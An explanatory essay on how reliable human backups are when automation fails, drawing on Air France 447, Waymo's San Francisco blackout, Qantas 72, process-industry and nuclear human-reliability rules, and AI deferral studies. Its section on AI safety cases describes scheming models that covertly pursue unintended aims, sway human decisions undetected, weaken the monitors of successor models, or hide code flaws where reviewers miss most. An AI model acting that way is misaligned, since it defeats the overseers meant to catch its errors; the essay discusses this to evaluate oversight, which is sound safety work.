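Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night on 1 June 2009 when its airspeed readings failed. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, wrote in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes.

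The aircraft, an Airbus A330, had three of these probes. Each had its own heating control and supplied a separate computer, so that a fault in one would not affect the others. But all three were flying through the same ice crystals. Crystals build up inside a probe when there are too many for its heater to melt, and the measured speed then falls, usually for a minute or two.

The lost readings affected several safeguards at once. The autopilot and the system that controlled the engines' thrust disconnected. The flight control computers switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The speed on the captain's display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The captain had left to rest, so the two copilots had to start flying by hand just as they lost the information they would normally use to judge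 their speed.

The product rule would be especially misleading here. Crews would lack a reliable airspeed in only a small share of all autopilot disconnections, but they lack one in nearly all disconnections caused by disagreeing airspeed readings.

The bad readings also affected the guidance the pilots saw. The flight director needs at least two consistent sources of air data, so its bars disappeared and returned several times as the readings changed. When they returned, they were set to maintain a rate of climb or descent, which for about ten seconds was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. A pilot who followed the bars would have kept climbing and losing speed. The recordings do not show whether the pilot followed them.

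Shared information explains why so many barriers failed together at the start, but not the whole accident. The crew still had their altitude, the angle of the nose and the engine settings. Airbus and Air France had a procedure for flying without reliable airspeed, in which pilots set a known nose angle and thrust. Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months.

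The pilots did not use the procedure. The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds and moved the controls rapidly from side to side. Research on startle offers one possible explanation for such large movements. The other copilot recognised after 11 seconds that they had lost the speed readings, and soon told the pilot flying to descend, but the pilot flying made corrections that were too small.

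The captain's speed display was correct again after 29 seconds. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three airspeed readings agreed, but by then a continuous stall warning was sounding and the pilot was still pulling the nose up. The crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. The BEA cited experiments in which people with a heavy workload ignored sounds that conflicted with what they saw.

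The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped after 54 seconds, as the captain returned to the cockpit, because the aircraft was in such an extreme position that the recorded speeds were invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. A pilot trying to stop the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

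The BEA's human factors group asked whether another crew in the same position would have responded in the same way. That question is about the conditional failure rate, which can't be determined from one crash.

### A power cut in San Francisco

In the third case, the human backups could answer the machines' requests but received too many at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer.

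The system had several barriers on paper: the car had a rule for dark signals, a person could check its decision, the car could stay still if nobody replied, and Waymo could take cars off the road. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests for checks had created a backlog. It had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment and had not adapted them to its larger fleet.

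Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed timetable in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable problems at first. At about 3 pm the company began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm requests to remote workers rose far above their usual level and responses slowed, leaving some cars waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain also told a public hearing in March that there were few problems early on and a growing overload by evening.

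Remote workers can quickly fall behind when requests increase, even if the questions get no harder and the workers stay just as careful. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. They can keep up with 38 requests a minute, but if 50 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a worker. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many cars it had for each remote worker.

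A yearly average would hide this problem. If workers answered a million requests in a year and were late with 10,000 of them, 99 per cent of their answers would be on time. But if all 10,000 late answers fell on one evening, nearly every car that needed help that evening might be stuck. Cars that share the same workers do not have separate backups, even if each car can reach a person.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars it operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so dividing 1,593 by the 7,000 signals would not give the remote workers' failure rate. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

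Waiting at a junction may be safe for one car on a quiet street, but it is less safe when many cars do it in an already congested city. In a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. The SFCTA reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

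Emergency services then had the same problem reaching a person at Waymo. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Engineers could test one car at one dark junction thousands of times, with a worker always ready to answer, and never discover the problem. To find it, they would have to test many cars requesting help at once. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request help less often.

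### The rescues that accident files leave out

The Tempe crash and flight 447 make human backups look bad partly because accident files leave out the handovers that went well. The claim that nearly half of driver-assistance crashes happen at takeover has the same limitation. So do the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which can show how crews failed but not how many crews succeeded.

Wang and Zhou's naturalistic recordings of drivers have the opposite problem, since they include only cases in which the driver took over. To avoid both kinds of selection, researchers have to observe operations without knowing how they will end.

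Airlines run safety audits in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on routine flights. PARC/CAST, a US working group of aviation specialists, used such observations in its 2013 report on flight deck automation, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*. Pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of normal flights. The group concluded that pilots frequently reduce risks in this way and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

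Holbrook and colleagues at NASA compared this figure with accident records in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). Between 2007 and 2016, airline jets made about 244 million flights worldwide and had 388 accidents. If pilots managed a malfunction on a fifth of those flights, they did so nearly 49 million times. If human error contributed to 80 per cent of the accidents, a commonly quoted share, it contributed to about 310. On these assumptions, pilots managed a malfunction more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed.

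This is strong evidence against the idea that people usually make things worse when equipment fails. Accident investigators see a few hundred flights on which people contributed to an accident, and almost none of the millions on which a crew noticed a fault, dealt with it and landed normally. Holbrook and colleagues argued that the industry should study these routine successes as well as the failures.

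But 1 in 157,000 is not how often pilots fail after automation hands them control. Many malfunctions are minor and leave the autopilot working, while many accidents involve no malfunction at all. Even if all 310 accidents had begun with a malfunction, the average would be a poor guide to the worst cases. Suppose that one malfunction in 10,000 was as serious as the one on flight 447, and that all the accidents came from this group. Crews would then have failed in more than 6 per cent of about 4,900 such malfunctions, with the overall rate still 1 in 157,000.

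### Qantas 72

A rescue in 2008 better shows what pilots can do after a serious failure. Qantas flight 72, also an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending intermittent false values, including for the angle at which the wings met the air. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to the false angles by pushing the nose down.

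The computers were supposed to ignore a faulty unit when the other two were working. But in a very specific situation, a software flaw let through several false spikes from one unit, and a protection meant to stop the pilots from stalling the aircraft put it into a dive.

The command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reported, but it threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. Nearly three minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down again, less severely. The pilots regained control both times. They could not rule out another dive, and many people had serious injuries, so they declared an emergency and diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia, where they landed about 47 minutes after the second dive.

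The pilots saved the aircraft, but *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (Australian Aviation, 2011) reports that 119 people were injured. Nobody could have reacted quickly enough to prevent the first dive. The human backup therefore succeeded if its purpose was to prevent a crash, but failed if its purpose was to prevent serious injuries.

Flights 72 and 447 used the same type of aircraft, and both were cruising at high altitude when false air data disrupted their automation. One difference was how much reliable information remained. On flight 72 the fault was in one of three units, so the crew still had reliable instruments to compare, whereas on flight 447 ice affected several probes at once. This fits the idea that people make better backups when the fault that disrupts the automation has not also corrupted their own information.

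Two flights are not enough to establish it. Flight 72 also flew in daylight with its captain at the controls, while flight 447 flew at night and its captain had left the cockpit. The crew of flight 447 could have flown safely without any airspeed reading for the minute or so that the problem lasted.

### What failure rate do these cases support?

None of these cases is enough to estimate how often people fail after a serious handover. For flight 447, that estimate would require a count of all the crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise. The BEA studied such events on A330s and A340s, but even a complete count might leave the rate very uncertain. If there had been 30 events and one crash, for example, the failure rate would be about 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 17 per cent. Events that crews handled without difficulty are also the least likely to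 be reported, and leaving them out would make the rate look too high.

For Uber, the comparison would be every occasion when the software was about to cause a crash and the operator had to notice without an alert. Counting takeovers would not be enough, because operators may have taken over when the car would have coped, and in other cases the car or another road user may have avoided a collision that the operator never noticed. Engineers could estimate some of these outcomes by replaying the recorded scenes in simulation, and could check video of each operator to see whether they were watching.

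Waymo could calculate a rate most easily, because its system can record every request and how long a worker took to answer. It could define a late answer as one that takes more than, say, 30 seconds, then compare the share of late answers on an ordinary evening with the share after 5 pm on 20 December. This would measure how often workers answered too late, but not how often they answered wrongly. Waymo would also need separate figures for each level of demand, since a rate from a quiet evening would not apply to the next power cut.

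## How much credit do safety standards and AI safety cases give the person?

Analysts seldom know how often the person fails when the automation has failed, but they still have to decide how much safety the person adds. Most industries use rules to decide this. Some rules assign the person a failure probability, while others set a minimum time to act or only require that somebody can intervene. A rule may reflect how well people perform on average, but it gives the right joint failure rate only if it reflects how well they perform once the automation has failed.

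### One failure in ten

Chemical plants and fuel depots use layer of protection analysis. The analyst picks an event that could start an accident, such as a faulty controller overfilling a tank, and estimates how often it happens. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failure and compares the result with a target. The multiplication uses the product rule, so the layers have to be independent.

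A person who responds to an alarm can count as one of the layers. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, assumes in its guidance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on 1 demand in 10. A company that has taken exceptional care over its alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them, may be able to claim 1 in 100, but no better. If a controller would otherwise overfill a tank once every 10 years, the usual credit of 1 in 10 reduces the estimated frequency to once every 100 years.

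The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot showed why the credit needs conditions. A tank's level gauge had stuck, and the control-room alarms relied on the same gauge, so they did not sound as petrol overflowed. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) later divided an alarm into four elements: the sensor, the device that announces the alarm, the operator, and the equipment the operator uses to make the plant safe. The alarm is fully independent only if none of these belongs to another layer of protection or was part of what started the accident. Otherwise, the simplest course is to give the alarm no credit.

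Analysts apply this condition to each cause separately. Suppose a tank can overflow because its level controller fails or because somebody opens the wrong valve. An alarm that uses the controller's sensor gets no credit for the first cause, but may get the usual 1 in 10 for the second.

*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) describes how the regulator applied these rules. Chambers, who helped to assess the fuel industry's studies after Buncefield, said HSE would also refuse credit if the operator had other demands on their time. The paper calls it "problematic" to show that an operator is independent, because the same person often runs the process and carries out the safety checks. At a fuel depot, one operator may calculate the free space in a tank, set the valves, watch the tank fill and respond to its alarms. An operator who has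 overestimated the free space may be slow to believe the alarm.

The operator must also have enough time to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out. The Leadership Group gave the example of a tank 20 metres high that holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. If the flow stops five minutes after the alarm, another 100 cubic metres will enter and raise the level by 20 centimetres. Engineers therefore set the alarm 20 centimetres below the automatic cut-off level, or 60 centimetres below if the operator needs 15 minutes. The group warned that analysts often find the right response obvious and so allow too little time. They should consider new operators, and experienced ones who have never seen that alarm.

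These conditions deal well with shared equipment, but they do much less about situations that are difficult for both the automation and the operator. A separate sensor is little help to an operator who faces dozens of alarms at once. The Leadership Group noted that operators might fail more often in an emergency and allowed analysts to use a figure above 0.1 when time is short, but it did not say how far above. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, more recent guidance on such alarms, does not cover the operator's reliability. The usual 0.1 is therefore an average for responses to alarms, after analysts exclude some of the cases where it would be badly wrong.

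The 1 in 10 figure is at least a cautious average. To claim a lower failure probability, a company must formally assess the whole alarm function, including each step of the operator's response. Installing a more reliable sensor is not enough. The Leadership Group also agreed with an industry recommendation that companies should not claim a failure probability below 1 in 100 for any safety function involving an operator's response.

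### Thirty minutes without help

Nuclear designers often assume that operators will do nothing useful for about the first 30 minutes of an accident, and they install automatic systems that can keep the reactor safe for that long. This means they don't have to estimate how operators will perform during that time. *Early initiation of safety systems*, which the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for its inspectors, covers this assumption, the reasons for departing from it and how to assess earlier action by operators.

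In effect, the designers set the operators' conditional failure rate to 100 per cent for the first half-hour, so they do not need to know whether the operators' failures depend on the plant's. Operators may still help, but the safety estimate does not rely on it.

The assumption does not cover operators who make things worse. At Three Mile Island in 1979, automatic systems began pumping emergency cooling water into the reactor. The operators cut the flow back within five minutes because a misleading reading suggested the system was too full. A designer can also argue for a shorter period. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* are mostly guidance and only sometimes refer to legal requirements.

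Keeping a reactor safe for half an hour without human help requires extra pumps, valves and power supplies. Reactor designers can provide them, but the same rule would make little sense for a car, because a car that could drive safely for 30 minutes after its automation failed would hardly need a driver as a backup.

### A formula for dependence

After the first half-hour, nuclear analysts do need a failure rate for the operators. Many use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC. The analyst starts with k, the probability that a person fails at a task if nothing that came before affects it. If an earlier task has failed, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, based on how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time:

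| Dependence | Failure probability after an earlier failure | If k = 0.01 | If k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.0595 | 0.145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.151 | 0.229 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each result is a weighted average of k and 1, where 1 means certain failure. The weight on 1 is 5 per cent for low dependence, 14.3 per cent for moderate and 50 per cent for high. So even a person who never fails in other conditions has a failure rate of 1 in 20 at low dependence.

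The choice of dependence level matters most for people who are normally reliable. If somebody fails once in 100 attempts, low dependence multiplies that rate by about 6 and high dependence by about 50. The choice matters little for somebody who usually fails. In a 1980 draft of the THERP handbook, an inspector who walks round a plant without a checklist has a 90 per cent chance of missing a given fault on the first day. Moderate dependence on a colleague's earlier miss raises this only to about 91 per cent. The NRC handbook gives no credit for a second inspector if two of them walk round together without a checklist.

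The formulas also indicate how much dependence the process industry's usual failure probability of 0.1 allows for. If an operator normally fails to respond correctly to 1 alarm in 100, low dependence raises the probability of failure to 0.06, which is still within 0.1, but moderate dependence raises it to 0.15.

In the earlier worked example, drivers failed in 1.49 per cent of all situations but in 46 per cent of real handovers. An analyst who knew only the average and chose low dependence would predict that drivers fail in 6.4 per cent of handovers. Choosing high dependence would give 51 per cent, which is much closer, but the analyst would have no reason to choose it from the average alone.

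THERP therefore uses a conditional failure rate, but the rate depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the weights in these equations never had a documented basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

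Yang and Park rearranged the formulas to estimate the weight from experiments. If the first task fails in w trials and both tasks fail in m of them, the weight as a percentage is:

a = 100 × (m − wk) / (w × (1 − k))

They applied this to student operators who were raising the power of a simulated reactor. In one pair of tasks, the students failed the first task in five trials, and in one of those five they also failed the second. With an assumed k of 0.001, this gives a weight of about 20 per cent. The weights for the eight pairs they list range from 20 to 100 per cent, all above THERP's moderate level.

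These results are preliminary and do not show that THERP's weights are generally too low. Each of the eight pairs had at least one trial in which both tasks failed, so the list includes no pair with a weight of zero. The samples are also tiny. One failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.5 to 72 per cent.

Researchers can use the same formula wherever they have counted joint failures. In the mammography study by Sossavi and colleagues, the second reader missed 12 per cent of cancers overall but 62 per cent of those the first reader had missed. The formula gives a weight of about 56 per cent, slightly above THERP's high-dependence level.

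Swain and Guttmann devised the formulas for one human action that follows another, not for a person who takes over from a machine. Nuclear analysts usually allow for the machine's failure by choosing k for the particular accident, with its time pressure and failed instruments. k is then also a conditional rate, but only if the analysts have correctly anticipated what the operators will face.

### What carmakers may assume about drivers

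Carmakers use the international standard ISO 26262 to assess hazards caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. They rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and controllability, which is whether the driver or other people could avoid the harm. A hazard is simply controllable if at least 99 per cent of drivers could usually avoid harm, and normally controllable if at least 90 per cent could. If fewer could, it is difficult to control or uncontrollable.

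For a potentially fatal fault in a common driving situation, a hazard in the last group requires the highest of the standard's four integrity levels, while a normally controllable hazard requires only the next level down. The target for random hardware failures is then ten times looser, at fewer than one in 10 million hours instead of fewer than one in 100 million. The standard therefore gives a driver who can cope nine times out of ten a credit similar to that of an operator at a fuel depot.

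In principle, the assessor judges controllability conditional on a particular failure in a particular situation. But under ISO 26262, the assessor can assume that the driver is licensed, obeys the law and is fit to drive. Someone who has supervised a reliable Level 2 system for months may meet this description and still not be watching the road closely enough.

The evidence can also be thin. The standard's guidance describes tests with 20 valid runs for each scenario. If drivers succeed in all 20, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 14 per cent would fail. That is not enough to show that the failure rate is within the 10 per cent limit for a normally controllable hazard.

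The exposure rating can also hide shared difficulty. A situation that takes up less than 1 per cent of driving time gets a low rating, which reduces the integrity the system needs. This is reasonable for a wire that is no more likely to break in fog than in sunshine, but not for a sensor that fails because of fog. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that reach their limits without a fault. In the worked example, fog made up 1 per cent of situations but accounted for 500 of the 501 joint failures. Cook and colleagues criticised a similar "time at risk" argument, in which designers play down the operator's role because the automation is in control nearly all the time.

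UN Regulation No. 157 relies less on estimates of driver performance. The driver normally has ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car stops automatically. When the regulation took effect in 2021, it covered speeds up to 60 km/h, at which a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds. Amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h, at which a car travels 361 metres in that time, but didn't extend the ten seconds. The car must also monitor whether the driver is available to take over, using signs such as blinking and head movements.

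The regulation's ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time in experiments, which is under three seconds. Like the nuclear 30-minute assumption, the automatic stop is designed for a person who does nothing. However, the regulation sets no limit on how often drivers may respond and then steer into another car. For those drivers, it relies on the ten seconds, without a measured conditional failure rate.

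The broader UN regulation on automated driving relies more on manufacturers' safety cases, together with audits, tests and monitoring of cars in use. The credit a driver gets will therefore depend partly on the evidence in each manufacturer's safety case.

### How quickly pilots respond

Aircraft makers have to make assumptions about how quickly pilots recognise and correct a failure. Under guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a test pilot simulating an autopilot fault during cruise waits three seconds after recognising the fault before acting. The delay represents a pilot whose hands are off the controls, so the assumption is conditional on the pilot's state, but it applies only after the pilot has recognised the fault.

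Boeing expected 737 MAX pilots to counter an unwanted activation of MCAS, which pushed the nose down, within about four seconds. Its simulator tests of this assumption reproduced the nose-down movement but not the false sensor reading that could cause it. In the two crashes, the false reading also made the control column shake and set off other warnings. In September 2019, the NTSB criticised the omission from the tests and recommended that safety assessments consider all the alerts and indications that might accompany a failure.

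In the notation used earlier, Boeing had measured h, the failure rate in a staged failure, when it needed h*, the rate in a real one. In 2020, the US Congress responded to the crashes by passing a law that required the FAA to make safety assessments of significant design changes use realistic pilot response times. The law moves certification towards conditional performance but does not define a realistic time. Manufacturers still have to show that their simulated failures include whatever would confuse a crew in a real one.

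### Human oversight of AI

The EU's AI Act regulates human backups but doesn't quantify their reliability. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

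The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has moved to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 covers cases where the AI fails silently as well as those where it asks for help. But it sets no minimum share of errors that the person must catch, on average or when the AI is wrong. Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate the system is, but no equivalent rule covers the overseer's accuracy. A provider could therefore install a stop button and train the overseer without measuring whether the overseer presses it when necessary.

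Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. Separate confirmation keeps one person from simply agreeing with the other, but if a photograph misled the system, both people are still working from that photograph.

AI developers have also begun to credit human oversight in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

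DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. It inferred that, to cause such harm under similar oversight, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have some awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. The argument therefore depends on human oversight, but DeepMind did not estimate how often that oversight fails.

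*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the evidence does not justify the safety case's conclusion. The second challenges the reliance on human oversight.

One of their objections is that DeepMind did not specify the oversight in practical terms. The safety case does not identify who reviews the model's work, what authority they have, how quickly they can intervene or how they would shut the model down. An alarm at a fuel depot would get no credit with gaps like these, because an analyst could not check whether the operator had the time and equipment to respond.

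Barrett and colleagues also doubted that overseeing a model is like overseeing an employee. A model can produce more work, more quickly, than people can realistically review. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they may all fail in the same way. Reviewers may become less careful as they come to trust the model, and commercial pressure may weaken oversight further.

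The reviewers cited past accidents as evidence that ordinary oversight can miss serious errors. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The second example is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe financial harm. Both were accidents, so they show that a harmful change can get past ordinary checks, but not how easily someone could get one through deliberately.

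DeepMind's own tests provide more direct evidence. In one test, according to Barrett and colleagues, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time. This is close to a conditional failure rate, because it measures how often people fail when a model is trying to mislead them. It is several times the 10 per cent failure rate usually assumed for an operator responding to an alarm. The test covered particular tasks, and time pressure or simple persuasion may explain part of the result, so the figure is not a general failure rate for human oversight. But it is a reason not to assume that oversight will nearly always work.

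The reviewers also worried that AI might help write the software people use to monitor AI. A model could then weaken the oversight of its successors, and a person who relied on those monitors would no longer be a separate safeguard. This is a more serious version of the problem at Buncefield, where the alarms depended on the gauge that had failed.

The review does not show that human oversight of Gemini 2.5 Pro would fail. DeepMind had already acknowledged several of the weaknesses the reviewers found, and they could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research. But they compared the problem with the ratings carmakers use for severity, exposure and controllability. They concluded that the safety case needed much stronger evidence because the potential harm was severe, exposure could be high if Google used the model widely,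 and controllability was uncertain.

Scheming would also make the person's average performance a particularly poor guide, because a scheming model could choose when to fail. Suppose an engineer reviews code written by an AI model and misses 1 per cent of serious flaws in short changes and 40 per cent in long ones. If 5 per cent of changes were long and flaws were equally likely in every change, the engineer would miss about 3 per cent of them. A model that hid flaws only in the long changes would get 40 per cent of them past the same engineer.

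## What happens when an AI model refers its uncertain cases to a person?

Even a model that isn't scheming can leave people with the cases they are worst at, if it refers its uncertain cases to them and they find those cases hard too. How often this happens depends partly on how the model selects the cases.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest form of deferral uses a confidence threshold. Suppose a model scores photographs of skin from 0 to 1, where the score is the estimated probability of melanoma, a skin cancer. A score of 0.03 then means that the model is 97 per cent confident there is no melanoma. The developers might let the model decide whenever it is at least 90 per cent confident, and send every photograph that scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to a doctor.

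Developers choose the threshold by weighing the model's errors against a penalty for each referral. The standard approach, rejection learning, gives every referral the same penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a referral, the model should refer a case whenever its own chance of being wrong is above 10 per cent. This makes sense if the doctor gets 10 per cent of every kind of case wrong. More generally, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved in *Predict Responsibly* that rejection learning optimises the whole system, doctor included, if the doctor's expected loss is the same on every case. If the doctor is better at some cases than others, a fixed penalty can make the model refer the wrong cases.

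### When the doctor is worse than the uncertain model

Madras and colleagues gave the example of a model that is very inaccurate at detecting melanomas without pigment, and therefore refers any case that might be one to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate at these, it may be better for the model to decide despite its uncertainty. The doctor may also know some illnesses well, and the model should refer those more readily than its confidence alone would suggest.

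Their alternative, learning to defer, takes account of the person's accuracy on each case. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag put the method on a firmer mathematical footing in 2020. Their rule, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, restate it, is to hand over case x when

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

The model should hand a case to the person when h(x), as defined earlier, is no greater than a(x), the chance that the model's answer is wrong.

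Some invented numbers show how much the choice of rule can matter:

| Type of case | Cases | Model is right | Doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 98% | 95% |
| Possible melanoma without pigment | 100 | 60% | 50% |
| Illness the doctor knows well | 100 | 85% | 95% |

On its own, the model would make 16 + 40 + 15 = 71 errors. The doctor alone would make 95, an average accuracy of 90.5 per cent. Developers who knew only this average might set the model to refer every case on which it was less than 90.5 per cent confident. The doctor would then make 55 errors on the last two groups, and the model would make 16 on the ordinary cases. The total would again be 71, so referring 200 cases to the doctor would not reduce the number of errors. The doctor's error rate on the referred cases would be 27.5 per cent, almost three times the overall rate of 9.5 per cent.

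Under the better rule, the model refers only cases of the illness that the doctor knows well, and total errors fall to 61. Forty of those errors are on melanomas without pigment, which the doctor no longer sees. The rule gives each case to the model or the doctor, whichever is less likely to get it wrong. If both are poor at it, the patient still needs another test or another doctor.

To apply the rule, developers have to estimate how accurate the person is on each kind of case. In Mozannar and Sontag's method, the model has one output for each possible answer and another for deferring to the person. Training raises the output for the correct answer on every example, but raises the deferral output only on examples the person answered correctly. After training, the model defers when the deferral output is at least as high as all the others.

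*Predict Responsibly* tested learning to defer with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent, and found that the method could make the whole system more accurate and less biased. If doctors are biased against one group of patients, for example, a less biased model should refer that group's cases less often.

In learning to defer, as *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes it, the model still either abstains and defers a case to a person or bypasses the person entirely. Deferral alone therefore provides no backup against silent failures, as with the chest scans. A person who oversees the system under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act would also need to see some of the cases the model doesn't defer.

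Assigning each case to either the person or the machine can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the person and the machine each have a different piece of information, and either alone is right half the time. Every deferral rule is then 50 per cent accurate, but a predictor that used both pieces would do better.

### Wildlife photographs

Developers usually estimate a person's accuracy from answers that people gave while working alone. They then assume that people will do equally well on cases that a model has passed to them. An early test of this assumption was Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. ("Selective prediction" is another name for methods in which a model answers only some cases.)

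They used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten of these contain no animal, because wind or heat has set off the camera. A model classified each photograph as containing an animal or not, and deferred about 1 per cent of them. On test photographs, the model was right for 97.8 per cent of those it did not defer. Its best guess was right for only 57.7 per cent of those it deferred, so it was good at picking out the photographs it might get wrong.

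The researchers then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the model's guess was right for exactly half. For 20 of the photographs, participants learned only that the model had deferred. For another 20 they saw only its prediction, for 20 they saw both, and for the last 20 they saw neither.

People were right 61.9 per cent of the time when they were told only that the model had deferred, and 58.4 per cent when they were told nothing. Overall, telling people about the deferral raised accuracy from 57.4 to 60.4 per cent, while showing them the model's prediction lowered it from 60.2 to 57.8 per cent. Bondi and colleagues suggested that people who knew the model had deferred expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but did not test this.

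The predictions did harm because people disagreed with the model more often when it was wrong, and some of them changed their minds after seeing its prediction. Accuracy on those cases fell by 8.7 percentage points, to 41.9 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Where the model was right, most people already agreed with it, so there were few left to persuade, and accuracy rose by 5.1 points. People also followed the model more when they were less sure of themselves.

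Even when people did not see the model's predictions, they had trouble with the same photographs as the model. They were right on 66.3 per cent of the photographs that the model classified correctly, but on only 50.5 per cent of those it got wrong. A coin toss would be right half the time, so people were almost no help on the photographs where help was most needed.

All these rates are much lower than people's accuracy on photographs in general. In the data used to design the deferral system, individual volunteers were right about 96 per cent of the time. A designer who relied on that figure would expect people to get about 4 per cent of the deferred photographs wrong, but in the experiment they got around 40 per cent wrong. The two error rates are not strictly comparable, though the differences in how they were measured are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. The volunteers in the design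 data were different people, and their own labels helped to determine which answers counted as correct. The error rate in the experiment also depends on how the 80 photographs were selected.

The people still did better than the model, which was right on half of the photographs in the experiment. Part of that advantage came from how the photographs were selected, since the model's guess was right for 57.7 per cent of all the photographs it deferred. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their results about messages would hold for other tasks or for experts.

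### "The model defers to you"

A study of hospital clinicians found that telling people about a deferral can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous difficulty in breathing. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease are common causes, and a patient may have any combination of them. Each has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians had to make three decisions about each patient.

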